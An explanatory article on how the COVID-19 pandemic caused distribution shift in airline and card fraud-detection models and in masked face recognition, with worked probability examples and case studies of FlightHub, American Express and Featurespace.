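# How COVID-19 broke fraud detection and face recognition: one-way tickets, changed spending and masked faces

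## What fraud detectors and face matchers learn, and what changed in 2020

Fraud detection and face recognition systems both learn from past examples, and both ran into trouble in early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people behaved and looked. A traveller stranded abroad bought a one-way ticket home for the next day, and the purchase looked like card theft to a fraud detector trained on earlier bookings. Another traveller wore a surgical mask at an airport gate, and the software failed to match her to her passport photograph. Neither had done anything wrong, but they no longer resembled the people in the training data. Researchers call such a difference between training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift.

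The two failures had different causes, and the difference starts with what each kind of model computes.

### From a transaction to a fraud score

Most fraud models are supervised, meaning developers train them on past cases with known outcomes. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the usual procedure for payment cards. Each past transaction becomes a row of features, x, describing the account (opening date, card limit), the payment (amount, time, terminal, type of merchant) and the customer. A single payment is hard to judge on its own, so developers add context, such as how often the customer normally buys and how much she spends. Each row also has a label, y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible,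 and developers then check the model on transactions they had held back.

The model gives each new transaction a fraud score. In the simplest case, the score estimates P(y = 1 | x), the probability that a transaction with features x is fraudulent. The score reflects only an association between the features and fraud, not the reason for it. If last-minute bookings get high scores, it is because they were fraudulent more often than other bookings in the training data.

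A threshold turns the score into a decision. A bank might decline every payment that scores above 0.9 and send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. Other operators fix the number of alerts instead. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built around data from the payment company Worldline. It scored transactions on 32 features and raised 100 alerts a day, because investigators can contact only a limited number of cardholders. A change in customers' habits alters how many people the system flags if the threshold is fixed, and which people it flags if the number of alerts is fixed.

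A false positive is a genuine transaction that the system flags as fraud. If the bank also refuses the payment, it is a false decline. False positives matter so much because fraud is rare. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* point out that at that rate, a program that always answers "not fraud" is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud.

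As a hypothetical but realistic example, suppose 2,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches them all but also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. That would produce 9,980 false positives, so about five in six flagged payments would be legitimate. If honest customers then changed their habits and the detector flagged 2% of their payments, the number of false positives would double even though the fraud hadn't changed.

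### From two photographs to a match

Face recognition at a passport gate usually checks whether two photographs, a stored one (the reference) and a new one (the probe), show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Watson break the process into two steps in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). First, a neural network converts each photograph into a template, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers meant to capture what distinguishes that face. Then a simpler program compares the two templates and returns a similarity score s. The system accepts the pair as the same person if s is at or above a threshold t, which the system's owner chooses.

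Unlike many fraud scores, the similarity score s is not a probability. It has no standard scale, so it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs. Grother and colleagues give the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One developer's algorithm scored the pair at 7,438.78 and another's scored it at 0.38308, and both results were strong matches.

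Two error rates describe such a system. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, define them for any threshold t:

- False non-match rate, FNMR(t): the share of same-person comparisons in which s < t, so that the system wrongly rejects them.
- False match rate, FMR(t): the share of different-person comparisons in which s ≥ t, so that the system wrongly accepts them.

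Raising t lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. Operators tend to start with the false match rate they can tolerate. To allow one wrong acceptance in 100,000, they compare photographs of many pairs of different people and set t at the score that only one pair in 100,000 reaches. Ngan and colleagues found that, with thresholds set this way, the most accurate pre-pandemic algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of people with uncovered faces in border-crossing photographs.

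Most systems then keep the threshold t fixed, so anything that lowers the scores of same-person pairs, such as bad lighting, ageing or a cloth mask, puts more honest travellers below it.

### Three kinds of shift

Both systems fit one notation. For a fraud model, x is the transaction and y is whether it is fraudulent. For a face matcher, x is the pair of photographs and y is whether they show the same person. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and right answer occurs, and distribution shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

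P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. MIT's example is a self-driving car trained on the sunny streets of San Francisco and then sent to snowy Boston. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in snow, but the car's training data included few images like that.

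In **concept shift**, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer, or a different probability of it. An MIT lecture uses the example of shopping recommendations in March 2020. Before the pandemic, someone who watched a lot of travel videos might well have bought a plane ticket, but during it, someone with the same viewing history was more likely to pay for a nature documentary. The lecture's strict definition also keeps P(x) fixed, but the inputs usually change too, and real examples where they don't are hard to find, according to the lecture.

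In **base-rate shift**, also called label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The classes become more or less common, but each still looks the same. The standard example is a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and used on mail that is 90% spam. By Bayes' rule, this shift also changes the probability that an individual message is spam. Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. When half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word is spam with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. When 90% is spam, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.002), or about 99%, so the old score is too low.

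Researchers use the terms for distribution shift loosely, so the equations are a safer guide than the names. The Fraud Detection Handbook applies "concept drift" to any change over time in transactions or frauds, including seasonal spending. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies covariate shift under "individual selection bias".

In fraud detection, the same booking, with the same features, was much more likely to be honest in 2020 than before. This is concept shift, mixed with a good deal of covariate shift. In face recognition, the right answer did not change. A photograph of a masked woman and her passport picture still show the same woman, so P(y | x) is unchanged and the shift is covariate. But a mask does more harm than an unfamiliar background would because, as Ngan and colleagues note, the nose and mouth contain information that is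 useful for recognition. The new pictures were less informative as well as unfamiliar, and better training can fix only the unfamiliarity.

During the crisis, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published an essay that named fraud detection among the affected systems. CSET attributed all such failures to a reliable signal becoming unreliable. That explanation fits the one-way ticket well but the mask less well, since the visible part of a face remained as good a clue to identity as before.

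### Why the models gave no warning

A fraud model returns a score for any row of numbers it can read, and a face matcher returns a similarity score for any two photographs it can turn into templates. Unless somebody adds a separate check, neither result shows how far the input is from the training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasted this with ordinary software, which returns an error when given the wrong type of input. The paper said that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" and that the people running them rarely checked incoming data for shifts.

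Monitoring a model's error rate is an obvious safeguard, but it requires labels, which in fraud detection come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company may learn that a transaction was fraudulent only after a manual investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment that the cardholder has disputed). Until then, a legitimate payment declined by mistake and a blocked theft can look the same in the bank's records.

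Operators can also monitor the inputs, which requires no labels. A statistical test compares recent transactions with the training data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. But live data differ from training data all the time, and Rabanser and colleagues observed that the differences are often harmless. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners still use input drift as a proxy for lost accuracy, even though the two correlate only weakly. A faulty database join that fills a column with zeros can trigger the same alarm as a real change in customers' behaviour.

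Monitoring a model's inputs can't detect concept shift if the inputs don't change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a hypothetical world where all cats are relabelled "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight while the photographs stay the same. No test on the photographs could detect the swap. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes the equivalent in fraud detection, where a model that nobody updates still assigns today's transaction the probability of fraud that was right yesterday.

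When a face matcher rejects a traveller because of a mask, the low score looks just like an impostor's. An officer at the gate can see the mask, but a bank has no similar way to see why a customer booked so late.

### How fast behaviour changed

Change is usually gradual, and developers plan for it. According to Dive into Deep Learning, extreme concept shifts are rare in practice, and a few training steps on new data usually keep a model current. Spring 2020 was an exception. Within weeks, governments closed borders and airlines cancelled flights, so people hurried home and then mostly stopped travelling. Offices shut, and much work and spending moved into the home. Businesses laid off staff, and large numbers of people applied for unemployment benefits, many for the first time. Widespread mask wearing came a little later than the changes in spending. By July, Ngan and colleagues described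 a widespread requirement to wear masks in public places, and they based their work on the expectation that border authorities would want to identify travellers without asking them to remove their masks.

Shopping provides the best-dated record of how quickly habits changed. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had regularly been among the ten most common searches on Amazon, but they dropped out within a few days, according to Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. In the week of 12 to 18 April, all ten were for pandemic goods, from toilet paper to N95 masks. The shift had begun at the end of February and, according to a summary of the article by the Benton Institute, peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States. A company trading in several countries therefore met the same shift at different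 times.

Changes in work also affected what people bought. Sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose 350% at the online clothing retailer Stitch Fix, as many of its customers now had to work from home (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*).

Published before-and-after measurements of a model's accuracy are much rarer than sales figures. One of the clearest comes from Instacart, whose shoppers fill customers' online orders in supermarkets. Its model predicts whether an item will be on the shelf and is trained on shoppers' records of which items they found. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, starting in mid-March 2020, the accuracy of Instacart's metric for how many items shoppers found in a store fell from 93% to 61%. Customers who had bought toilet paper only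 occasionally were clearing the shelves of it, so a product that had long been in stock was suddenly likely to be missing. In the terms above, this was largely a concept shift. The numbers are Instacart's own and cover one metric at one firm, but the fall was so large that the old model had almost certainly stopped working.

Instacart's engineers responded by training on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, accepting a smaller sample to keep it recent. They also recalculated the predictions every hour rather than every three hours. By June the metric was about 85%, still below its old level. Instacart later reported that models adapt slowly in such crises because they need many new observations, so it also changed the thresholds for showing an item as available while the models adapted.

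Instacart got feedback much faster than a bank could, because its shoppers reported what was on the shelf as they filled each order. Its engineers could see the accuracy fall and had new labels to train on almost at once, while card issuers were still waiting for chargebacks.

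## Why one-way and last-minute tickets stopped being a sign of fraud

Chargebacks arrive slowly, which also explains why airlines came to distrust late bookings. A thief who pays for a flight with a stolen card needs the passenger to fly before the cardholder notices the charge. Booking shortly before departure makes this easier, so a one-way ticket for the next day was a useful warning sign for years, until large numbers of honest people began buying such tickets in 2020.

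### Why thieves book late

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number on 1 March to buy a seat on a flight leaving on 1 May. The cardholder will probably see the charge on a statement and dispute it, and the airline can cancel the ticket weeks before departure. If the flight leaves on 2 March instead, the passenger has landed before anyone complains. The cardholder still gets the money back, so the airline has carried the passenger without being paid.

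Hutchings (2018) studied this trade in *Travel fraud*, using 13 interviews, mostly with airlines, police and analysts, and 47 discussion threads from an online black market. Criminals had found that booking close to departure can work, because airlines need time to detect a fraud and more time to confirm it with the bank that issued the card, sometimes across time zones and languages. The bank has little reason to hurry, since the airline or travel agency generally bears the loss.

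Thieves often sell the tickets they buy with stolen cards to other people. Black-market sellers in Hutchings's study offered travel at roughly 20% to 75% of the market price, and Krebs on Security (2012) described sellers who bought at the last minute with stolen cards and charged 25% to 35%. INTERPOL's *Airline ticket fraud* warns the public about others who sell through websites that look like ordinary travel agencies. One law enforcement officer told Hutchings that perhaps 5% to 10% of people travelling on such tickets did not know anything was wrong. Most people who fly on these tickets use their own names and genuine passports, so an identity check at the gate does not detect the stolen card.

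Thieves' preference for one-way tickets is less well documented. A likely reason is that a return leg costs more, and the airline may cancel the booking before the return flight days or weeks later. According to ARC (2017), the clearing house for tickets sold by US travel agencies, one-way tickets rose from 29% of the total in 2014 to 42% in early 2017. So many honest people bought one-way tickets that the missing return leg couldn't single out many thieves, and short notice was probably the stronger warning sign.

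*Fraud in the airline industry* (2020), from the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), estimates that airlines lose at least $1 billion a year to payment fraud, and 1.2% of the revenue from their websites and mobile sales. The average fraudulent ticket purchase was worth $1,930, against $606 for a legitimate one. The paper describes fraudsters who wait until outside office hours, when the trained staff have gone home, to book flights that leave soon.

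Airlines also rejected an average of 3.8% of bookings on suspicion of fraud. This figure and the 1.2% come from CyberSource's *Benchmark Study* (2018), which surveyed airline fraud managers in mid-2017. The samples were small, with 50 answers for the first figure and 40 for the second. The survey also found that staff checked 18% of bookings by hand, so airlines were already treating many customers as suspects before the pandemic.

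### What honest travellers did in 2020

At about ten o'clock on a Thursday evening in August 2020, the British government announced that people arriving from France after 4 a.m. on Saturday would have to isolate for 14 days. In the next hour, 12,000 people tried to book Channel Tunnel trains, compared with hundreds normally, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*. That night, one family of four on holiday in Nice rushed to book an early flight home, spending about £800. Some flights from Paris to Britain cost more than £450, compared with £66 for a seat on the Saturday.

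A fraud model would rate a booking like that as risky because it was for the next day, was expensive, probably had no return leg, and was made late in the evening, when thieves also like to buy.

Strachan (2020), in *Supporting airlines as they defend against pandemic-related fraud trends*, described this problem two months later. Strachan managed fraud risk at Cybersource, a Visa-owned payment company that sold fraud screening to airlines. He wrote that quarantine announcements could cause a spike in last-minute one-way bookings as people rushed home. Before the pandemic, screening systems would have been right to flag these bookings as high risk, but this was "no longer always the case". He gave no figures, but warned that airlines relying only on machine learning might see more false positives, and advised them to add human judgement.

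Passengers booked much later after the pandemic began. IATA's *Airlines have little visibility of demand for the Northern Winter season* (2020) reports that the share of passengers booking within three days of departure rose from 18% in May 2019 to 41% in May 2020, while the share booking more than 20 days ahead fell from 49% to 29%. On domestic flights in China, where late booking was already common, IATA (2020) found that the share booking within three days rose from 46% to 61% in the months after the outbreak.

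One-way tickets also became more common, though less dramatically. Before the crisis, 55% of airline bookings were round trips, but at the low point 60% were one-way, according to EveryMundo's *One way bookings recover faster than round trip bookings*. One-way searches on the travel site Skyscanner rose sharply in March as people tried to get home before borders closed. In August, the one-way share of searches was still up 11% on the year before, according to WiT's *One-way trips, shorter booking windows* (2020), a summary of Skyscanner's findings.

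By then few people were still hurrying home, so there had to be another reason one-way bookings were holding up. Riskified's *Nothing Is the Same* gives one explanation. Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, saw return bookings fall by close to 70% as soon as lockdowns began, and at first attributed the relative strength of one-way tickets to people travelling home. Later it pointed to customers who could not plan more than a few weeks ahead. From June to August, bookings made 2 to 14 days before departure grew the most, while those made 30 to 60 days ahead dropped significantly. EveryMundo suggests that some travellers bought a separate one-way ticket for each leg so they could change their plans.

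Uncertainty about travel rules lasted much longer than the few days of a rush home. IATA's *Late booking behavior is still widespread in domestic travel* (2021) found that 49% of domestic passengers worldwide booked within a week of travel in April 2021, up from 38% two years earlier. In the United States and China, booking times had almost returned to their pre-pandemic pattern. An airline selling in many countries would have needed to trust late bookings for longer in some markets than in others.

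*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) compared one airline's booking requests from before March 2020 with requests made in September 2020. In September, customers booked closer to departure, and they chose one-way trips and travelled alone more often.

These changes broke one of the airline's pricing models, which predicted whether a customer would buy an extra, such as a choice of seat. Its developers had trained it on data from March to December 2019, and its AUC fell from 75% to 50%. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random buyer a higher score than a random non-buyer, so 50% is no better than chance. Garg and colleagues found both covariate shift and concept shift in the data. Many fraud models use the same features, such as days before departure and trip type, but they predict fraud rather than purchases and might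 have held up better or worse.

### How a good signal lost its value

Honest travellers alone can make a fraud signal unreliable. In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 bookings are fraudulent. Half of the fraudulent bookings are last-minute and one-way, compared with only 5% of the genuine ones. A simple system flags every last-minute one-way booking.

It flags 500 of the 1,000 frauds and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine bookings. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged booking is fraudulent. Writing L for a last-minute one-way booking:

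P(fraud | L) = P(L | fraud) P(fraud) / [P(L | fraud) P(fraud) + P(L | genuine) P(genuine)]

= (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

So even in normal times, more than nine in ten flagged bookings are legitimate. The flag is still useful because a flagged booking is about nine times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

If the share of genuine customers who book this way rises from 5% to 40% while the thieves behave as before, the system still catches 500 thieves. But it also flags 39,600 genuine bookings, so only 1.2% of the bookings it flags are fraudulent.

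Genuine travel also collapsed, so fraud made up a larger share of the remaining bookings. If fraud rises to 4% of bookings, then 100,000 bookings contain 4,000 frauds and 96,000 genuine purchases. The system flags 2,000 of the frauds and 38,400 of the genuine purchases, so only about 5% of the bookings it flags are fraudulent.

| Illustrative case, per 100,000 bookings | Fraud among all bookings | Frauds flagged | Genuine bookings flagged | Flags that are right |
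|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 1% | 500 | 4,950 | 9.2% |
| Honest travellers book late and one-way | 1% | 500 | 39,600 | 1.2% |
| Fraud also becomes a larger share | 4% | 2,000 | 38,400 | 5.0% |

The flag adds almost nothing in the last row, even though the row looks like a partial recovery. Fraud there is 4% of all bookings, so an airline that picked bookings at random would be right 4% of the time. The signal was strong at first because a fraudulent booking was ten times as likely as a genuine one to be last-minute and one-way (50% against 5%). Afterwards it was only 1.25 times as likely (50% against 40%), and changing the amount of fraud doesn't alter that ratio.

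The first change, from 5% to 40%, combines covariate shift with concept shift. The second, from 1% to 4%, is a base-rate shift, which raises the probability of fraud for every kind of booking. A model trained under the conditions in the first row would still give a late one-way booking a fraud score of 9.2%, which is too high in both later cases.

The jump to 4% is plausible given how far travel fell. IATA (2021) reports that international passenger demand in 2020 was 75.6% below its 2019 level. If genuine bookings fell by that much and thieves kept making 1,000 attempts, about 24,200 genuine bookings would remain and fraud would make up 4.0% of the total. The system would flag about 9,700 genuine bookings, almost twice as many as before the pandemic, even though there would be only about a quarter as many bookings overall.

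It is uncertain whether thieves kept up their attempts, since their customers couldn't easily fly either. In Visa's *Global Fraud Report 2021* (2021), around three-quarters of merchants reported more fraud attacks and a higher fraud rate because of COVID, but that survey covered online merchants in general. Some thieves may have been waiting for travel to pick up. Strachan wrote that some airlines were seeing many new accounts loaded with loyalty points, probably stolen, which he expected criminals to use when it did.

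Other numbers in the example tend to exaggerate the change. IATA's measured shares of 18% and 41% cover all tickets booked within three days of departure, including return tickets, so the share of customers whose bookings were both late and one-way must have been smaller than 41%. If the system flagged every booking made within three days, and half of frauds were still in that group, the share of correct flags would drop from 2.7% to 1.2%. This drop is much smaller than the one from 9.2% because late booking was already fairly common in 2019.

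Fraud may also be rarer than 1%. Visa's *The next step in payment security* (2026) puts European airlines' fraud rate at 0.059% of sales for payments within a region and 0.244% for payments between regions. These rates count money rather than bookings, and they presumably leave out attempts that airlines blocked. At a fraud rate of 0.244%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 2.4% to 0.3%. Both shares are lower than in the main example, but the proportional drop is still about seven-eighths.

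Fraud models weigh many features together. A customer who has flown with an airline for ten years and pays with her usual card may get a low fraud score even if she books a one-way ticket for tomorrow. The travellers most at risk of a false decline were probably those with little history, such as new customers and people paying from an unfamiliar country because they were stranded there.

A surge in flags causes problems even when staff check each booking before refusing it. In the example, the number of flagged bookings rises more than sevenfold, from 5,450 to 40,100. If staff could still review only 5,450 of them, chosen at random, they would find about 68 frauds instead of 500. The airline would have to make the other flagged customers wait, or accept or refuse their bookings without a check.

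### Thieves can use the safer-looking ticket

A model with outdated risk estimates also makes the opposite mistake of rating bookings as safe when they have become riskier. In the example, 0.5% of bookings outside the flagged group are fraudulent at the start. After honest travellers move into the flagged group and fraud rises to 4% of all bookings, that share reaches 3.4%, more than six times as high, even though the thieves have not changed their habits.

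Riskified warned that fraudsters could exploit return tickets, because systems still using pre-pandemic standards treated them as safer. It also warned that thieves could go unnoticed among the growing number of honest customers buying domestic tickets. These were predictions from a company with a product to sell, and Riskified published no count of frauds involving return tickets.

Strachan described a more elaborate trick. The thief books a flight several months ahead, which looks safe, and waits for the airline to approve the payment. Then he changes the booking to a flight leaving within days, assuming that nobody screens changes. Airlines had dropped their change fees to reassure customers, so the switch cost nothing. Hutchings had noted before the pandemic that airlines did not always run their fraud checks on changes to bookings. Strachan advised them to start doing so.

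In a variation, the thief cancels the early booking, takes a voucher and spends it on another flight, hoping that a purchase made with a voucher will attract less scrutiny. In both cases, the model may score the early booking correctly based on the information available. A ticket bought four months ahead is less likely to be fraudulent, until thieves learn that the system treats early bookings as lower risk.

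This makes it risky to reverse the old rule. An airline that stopped checking late bookings in April 2020 would have spared many honest travellers a check, but thieves still had a reason to book late, because a stolen card then had to work only until take-off.

### FlightHub and its two rescuers

The clearest account of a travel company's own fraud model failing is about FlightHub, an online travel agency in Montreal. The account comes from two vendors that both present FlightHub as a satisfied customer.

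In *Flying High Again with a Better Online Travel Purchase Experience*, an interview by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, Drayton Williams, who ran fraud investigations at FlightHub, said the company first used a rules-based system that was hard to adapt to travel, then built its own model. That model "worked well until COVID hit". People relocating because of the pandemic then replaced customers visiting relatives or going on holiday, and the model struggled to tell the new legitimate bookings from fraud.

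FlightHub sold tickets on thin margins, and each chargeback cost it the price of the ticket as well as the profit on the sale. But refusing good customers meant losing sales at a time when it had few.

Riskified's *Navigating Uncertainty With Flying Colors* describes how FlightHub's fraud detection failed when customers began booking for the next day instead of months in advance. The system sent more orders to human reviewers and rejected more legitimate ones. Customers waited up to 20 or 30 minutes for a decision, and many contacted customer service to ask where their confirmation was. Reviewing the queue took nearly all of the fraud team's time, which left little for studying how fraud was changing.

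FlightHub brought in Riskified in the summer of 2020. Riskified reports that FlightHub's approval rate rose by 30% and manual reviews fell by 80%. In February 2021 FlightHub also began using Amazon Fraud Detector, a service that trains a model on a customer's own records. Williams supplied past checkouts with 20 to 25 attributes, including account details and earlier purchases. According to AWS, FlightHub's "abort rate" then dropped from 5% to below 2%, and its chargeback rate was the lowest in the company's history.

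Neither vendor mentions the other, although Amazon's service started only months after Riskified's, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from either service or from the gradual return of normal travel. FlightHub also kept using its old model to flag suspicious checkouts, and used Amazon's service to decide which of those to let through.

The results suggest that FlightHub had been refusing many honest customers. If most of the bookings it turned away had been fraudulent, accepting more of them should have led to more chargebacks, but the company reports fewer. These results come from only one travel agency, though, and both accounts of them are marketing material.

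No airline seems to have published a false-decline rate for 2020. IATA and others quote a 3.8% rejection rate, but it dates from 2017 and counts every rejected booking, including those the airline was right to reject. To measure false declines, an airline would have to follow up with the customers it refused, or accept a random sample of flagged bookings and count how many cardholders complained.

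There is good evidence that honest travellers changed how they booked, but only thin evidence that fraud models refused many of them. IATA's figures leave little doubt that honest travellers booked much later in 2020, and several companies' data show the move to one-way tickets. The evidence for the refusals comes from practitioners at Cybersource, Riskified and FlightHub. They were well placed to see the problem, and their accounts agree, but none of them says how many travellers were refused.

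### Late bookings in 2025 and 2026

Last-minute booking is a sign of fraud again, though not a strong one. Riskified's 2025 report on travel fraud, based on 2024 data, found that a fraudster was 80% more likely than a good customer to buy a ticket within a week of departure. It gave the old reason, that a late booking leaves less time for a chargeback before the flight, and added that sellers hurry to fill seats. Riskified's 2026 report found that last-minute airline bookings throughout 2025 were 2.3 times as risky as other bookings.

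The two numbers measure different things, and the signal may have been equally strong in both years. The 80% is how much more often thieves book late than honest customers do, a ratio of 1.8. The 2.3 is how many times as risky late bookings are as early ones. If 20% of genuine customers book late, a ratio of 1.8 means that 36% of thieves do, which makes late bookings 2.25 times as risky as early ones, close to the 2.3.

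A ratio of 1.8 is far below the tenfold difference in the example above, which was for bookings that were both late and one-way. If 1% of all bookings were fraudulent, fewer than 2% of the late ones would be. Riskified says that last-minute bookings carry a higher risk of false declines, and it expects surges in legitimate bookings to keep happening. Football fans at the 2026 World Cup booked expensive trips through several cities and changed them at short notice, often from different devices and places. Riskified noted that older fraud systems could mistake this for a stolen account. Without a comparable figure from before 2020, nobody can say whether late booking is again as strong a sign of fraud as it was then.

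Thieves still use the trick that Strachan described in 2020. Riskified reports that they increasingly buy flights months in advance and then ask the seller to change the date, route or passenger's name. Its 2025 report described thieves who paid the change fee with the same stolen card, so the fraud often came to light only after the flight. A model that scores only the original purchase would treat such a ticket as an early booking, even if the passenger left the next day.

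## Card fraud models when everyone's spending changed at once

An airline may sell someone two or three tickets a year, but her card issuer handles her payments every week, so it has a detailed record of her spending habits. Card fraud models rely heavily on these records. In March 2020, millions of them went out of date at about the same time.

### How a card model judges a purchase

A card model compares a new purchase with the cardholder's own past spending and with patterns common in earlier frauds. Scott Zoldi of the analytics company FICO said in a 2016 interview with Siegel, founder of the Predictive Analytics World conferences, that FICO's Falcon system scores a transaction using the cardholder's spending history and the characteristics of the merchant and the card.

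*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) used data on online payments from a major French bank. It described each payment with 145 features, including the time since the card's last transaction and rolling averages computed from the card's history.

One simple way to measure an unusual amount is to subtract the customer's average, μ, from the new amount, a, and divide by the standard deviation, σ, which describes how much her spending normally varies:

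z = (a − μ) / σ

If her supermarket bills average $60 with a standard deviation of $15, a $180 trip to fill the cupboards gives z = 8. Before the pandemic, few legitimate purchases would have been that far from the customer's average.

One odd feature is rarely enough to decline a payment, but several together can be. If the features are independent among frauds and among genuine purchases, Bayes' rule multiplies their effects:

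odds of fraud = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

Each r is a feature's frequency among frauds divided by its frequency among genuine purchases. Suppose 0.2% of purchases are fraudulent, and four features are each 4.5 times as common among frauds as among genuine purchases: a new merchant, an unusually large amount, an odd hour and a new delivery address. A purchase with one of these features has a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent, and one with all four has a 45% chance.

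Multiplying the risks from a large order, an unfamiliar website, a late hour and a different delivery address is sound in normal times, because few honest customers do all four things at once. But in lockdown, a woman who had always bought groceries in person after work might place a large order with an unfamiliar website at midnight and have it sent to her mother's house. Lockdown explains all four features, but multiplying their risks treats them as four separate pieces of evidence against her.

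If each feature appears in 10% of genuine purchases, independently of the others, then all four appear together in 100 purchases per million. If each becomes three times as common but they stay independent, 8,100 purchases per million have all four. If the same customers account for all four, the number could reach 300,000. The real figure would be somewhere between those last two figures, but the upper limit shows how much harm a shared cause can do. Models built from decision trees can learn which features tend to occur together, but only from the combinations in their training data.

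In an ordinary week, some customers move house or go on holiday, so the bank's reviewers get a fairly steady flow of unusual but honest purchases. The problem was worse in March 2020 because a large share of customers changed their spending habits within the same few weeks.

### American Express and Gen X

Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* is the fullest account of how a card company handled the sudden change in spending, and it draws on interviews with American Express staff. The company was about to release a new fraud model, Gen X, when Covid hit. The X apparently stands for ten, since Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at American Express* describes the model as the tenth generation.

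Gen X is a gradient boosting machine, a sequence of more than 1,000 decision trees. Each tree is a short series of tests, such as whether the customer has visited this store in the last six months, or whether the amount is comparatively high. In the usual form of the method, each tree ends in a number, and developers train each new tree to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. The model adds the numbers up and converts the total into a probability:

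F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

P(fraud | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

F(x) is the logarithm of the odds of fraud, so adding to it multiplies the odds, as in the example above. An order can therefore get a high score when many trees each add a little. If the score is above a threshold, American Express declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether she made it.

The team began planning the release in January 2020, felt ready in February and expected to finish in March. Then India and the United States, where its members worked, went into lockdown. The team had been testing Gen X on different scenarios, as it did with every new model, but many of the model's assumptions no longer made sense. Supermarkets were full of new customers, who went from store to store looking for supplies. People who used to shop in person were buying pyjamas and prescriptions online, and many were spending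 large sums at once.

The team decided to overhaul Gen X rather than release it. Meanwhile, other staff monitored the disruption and wrote manual overrides for types of transaction that a pre-pandemic model would probably treat as suspicious. The modellers also added features to Gen X so they could analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts more quickly.

Part of the delay was due to computing power, which American Express rented from Amazon. Staff said there wasn't enough of it once the rest of the world had moved online. Testing a single idea took up to a month. The team worked at weekends, when servers were easier to get, but a stage that normally took weeks still lasted from about March to September. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how badly the pandemic had damaged the model.

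In mid-November 2020, American Express switched on its Gen X fraud model for 10% of its cardholders worldwide. Staff watched nervously for two weeks and saw no crisis, and by January 2021 the model covered all 112 million cards. The process, which should have taken about three months, took nearly a year.

The 30% improvement in fraud detection that writers sometimes credit to Gen X belongs to the company's first machine learning model, released in 2014, which the company compared with older logistic regression models. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) describes a complex algorithm that was 30% better than its predecessors, then recounts the 2020 delay as if it involved the same model. Tech Brew gives no accuracy figure for Gen X.

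The case is good evidence that the pandemic undermined a model before its release. It is weaker evidence of how many customers American Express wrongly declined, because the company published no count. Staff judged the launch partly by whether complaints reached the phone teams, but a customer whose card is declined may use another one instead of complaining. A study of 20 million US debit cardholders by the payments company Fiserv, reported in ABA Banking Journal (2020), suggests that about 20% stop using a card after more than one false decline in six months.

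### A contraction of old habits

David Excell, founder of the fraud detection company Featurespace, told Heaven for the May 2020 MIT Technology Review article that the pandemic had not hit its system too badly. He called the change in people's spending "a contraction of their old habits". They still bought things on Amazon and subscribed to Netflix, but they had mostly stopped buying expensive items and spending in new places, both of which tend to raise suspicion.

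A fraud model scores only the purchases that people make. A customer who stops going to restaurants and cancels her holiday has changed her behaviour a great deal, but the payments she no longer makes don't set off any alerts.

Featurespace's engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which were unusual, mid-priced purchases that a fraud detector might flag. Excell described a narrow adjustment, though some retellings make it sound like a general overhaul of the company's models. ACI Worldwide's *COVID-19 Crisis Drives Changes in eCommerce Purchasing Behaviors* (2020), an analysis of hundreds of millions of online transactions, found a similar surge, with March purchases of garden essentials up 163% on the year before and DIY products up 136%.

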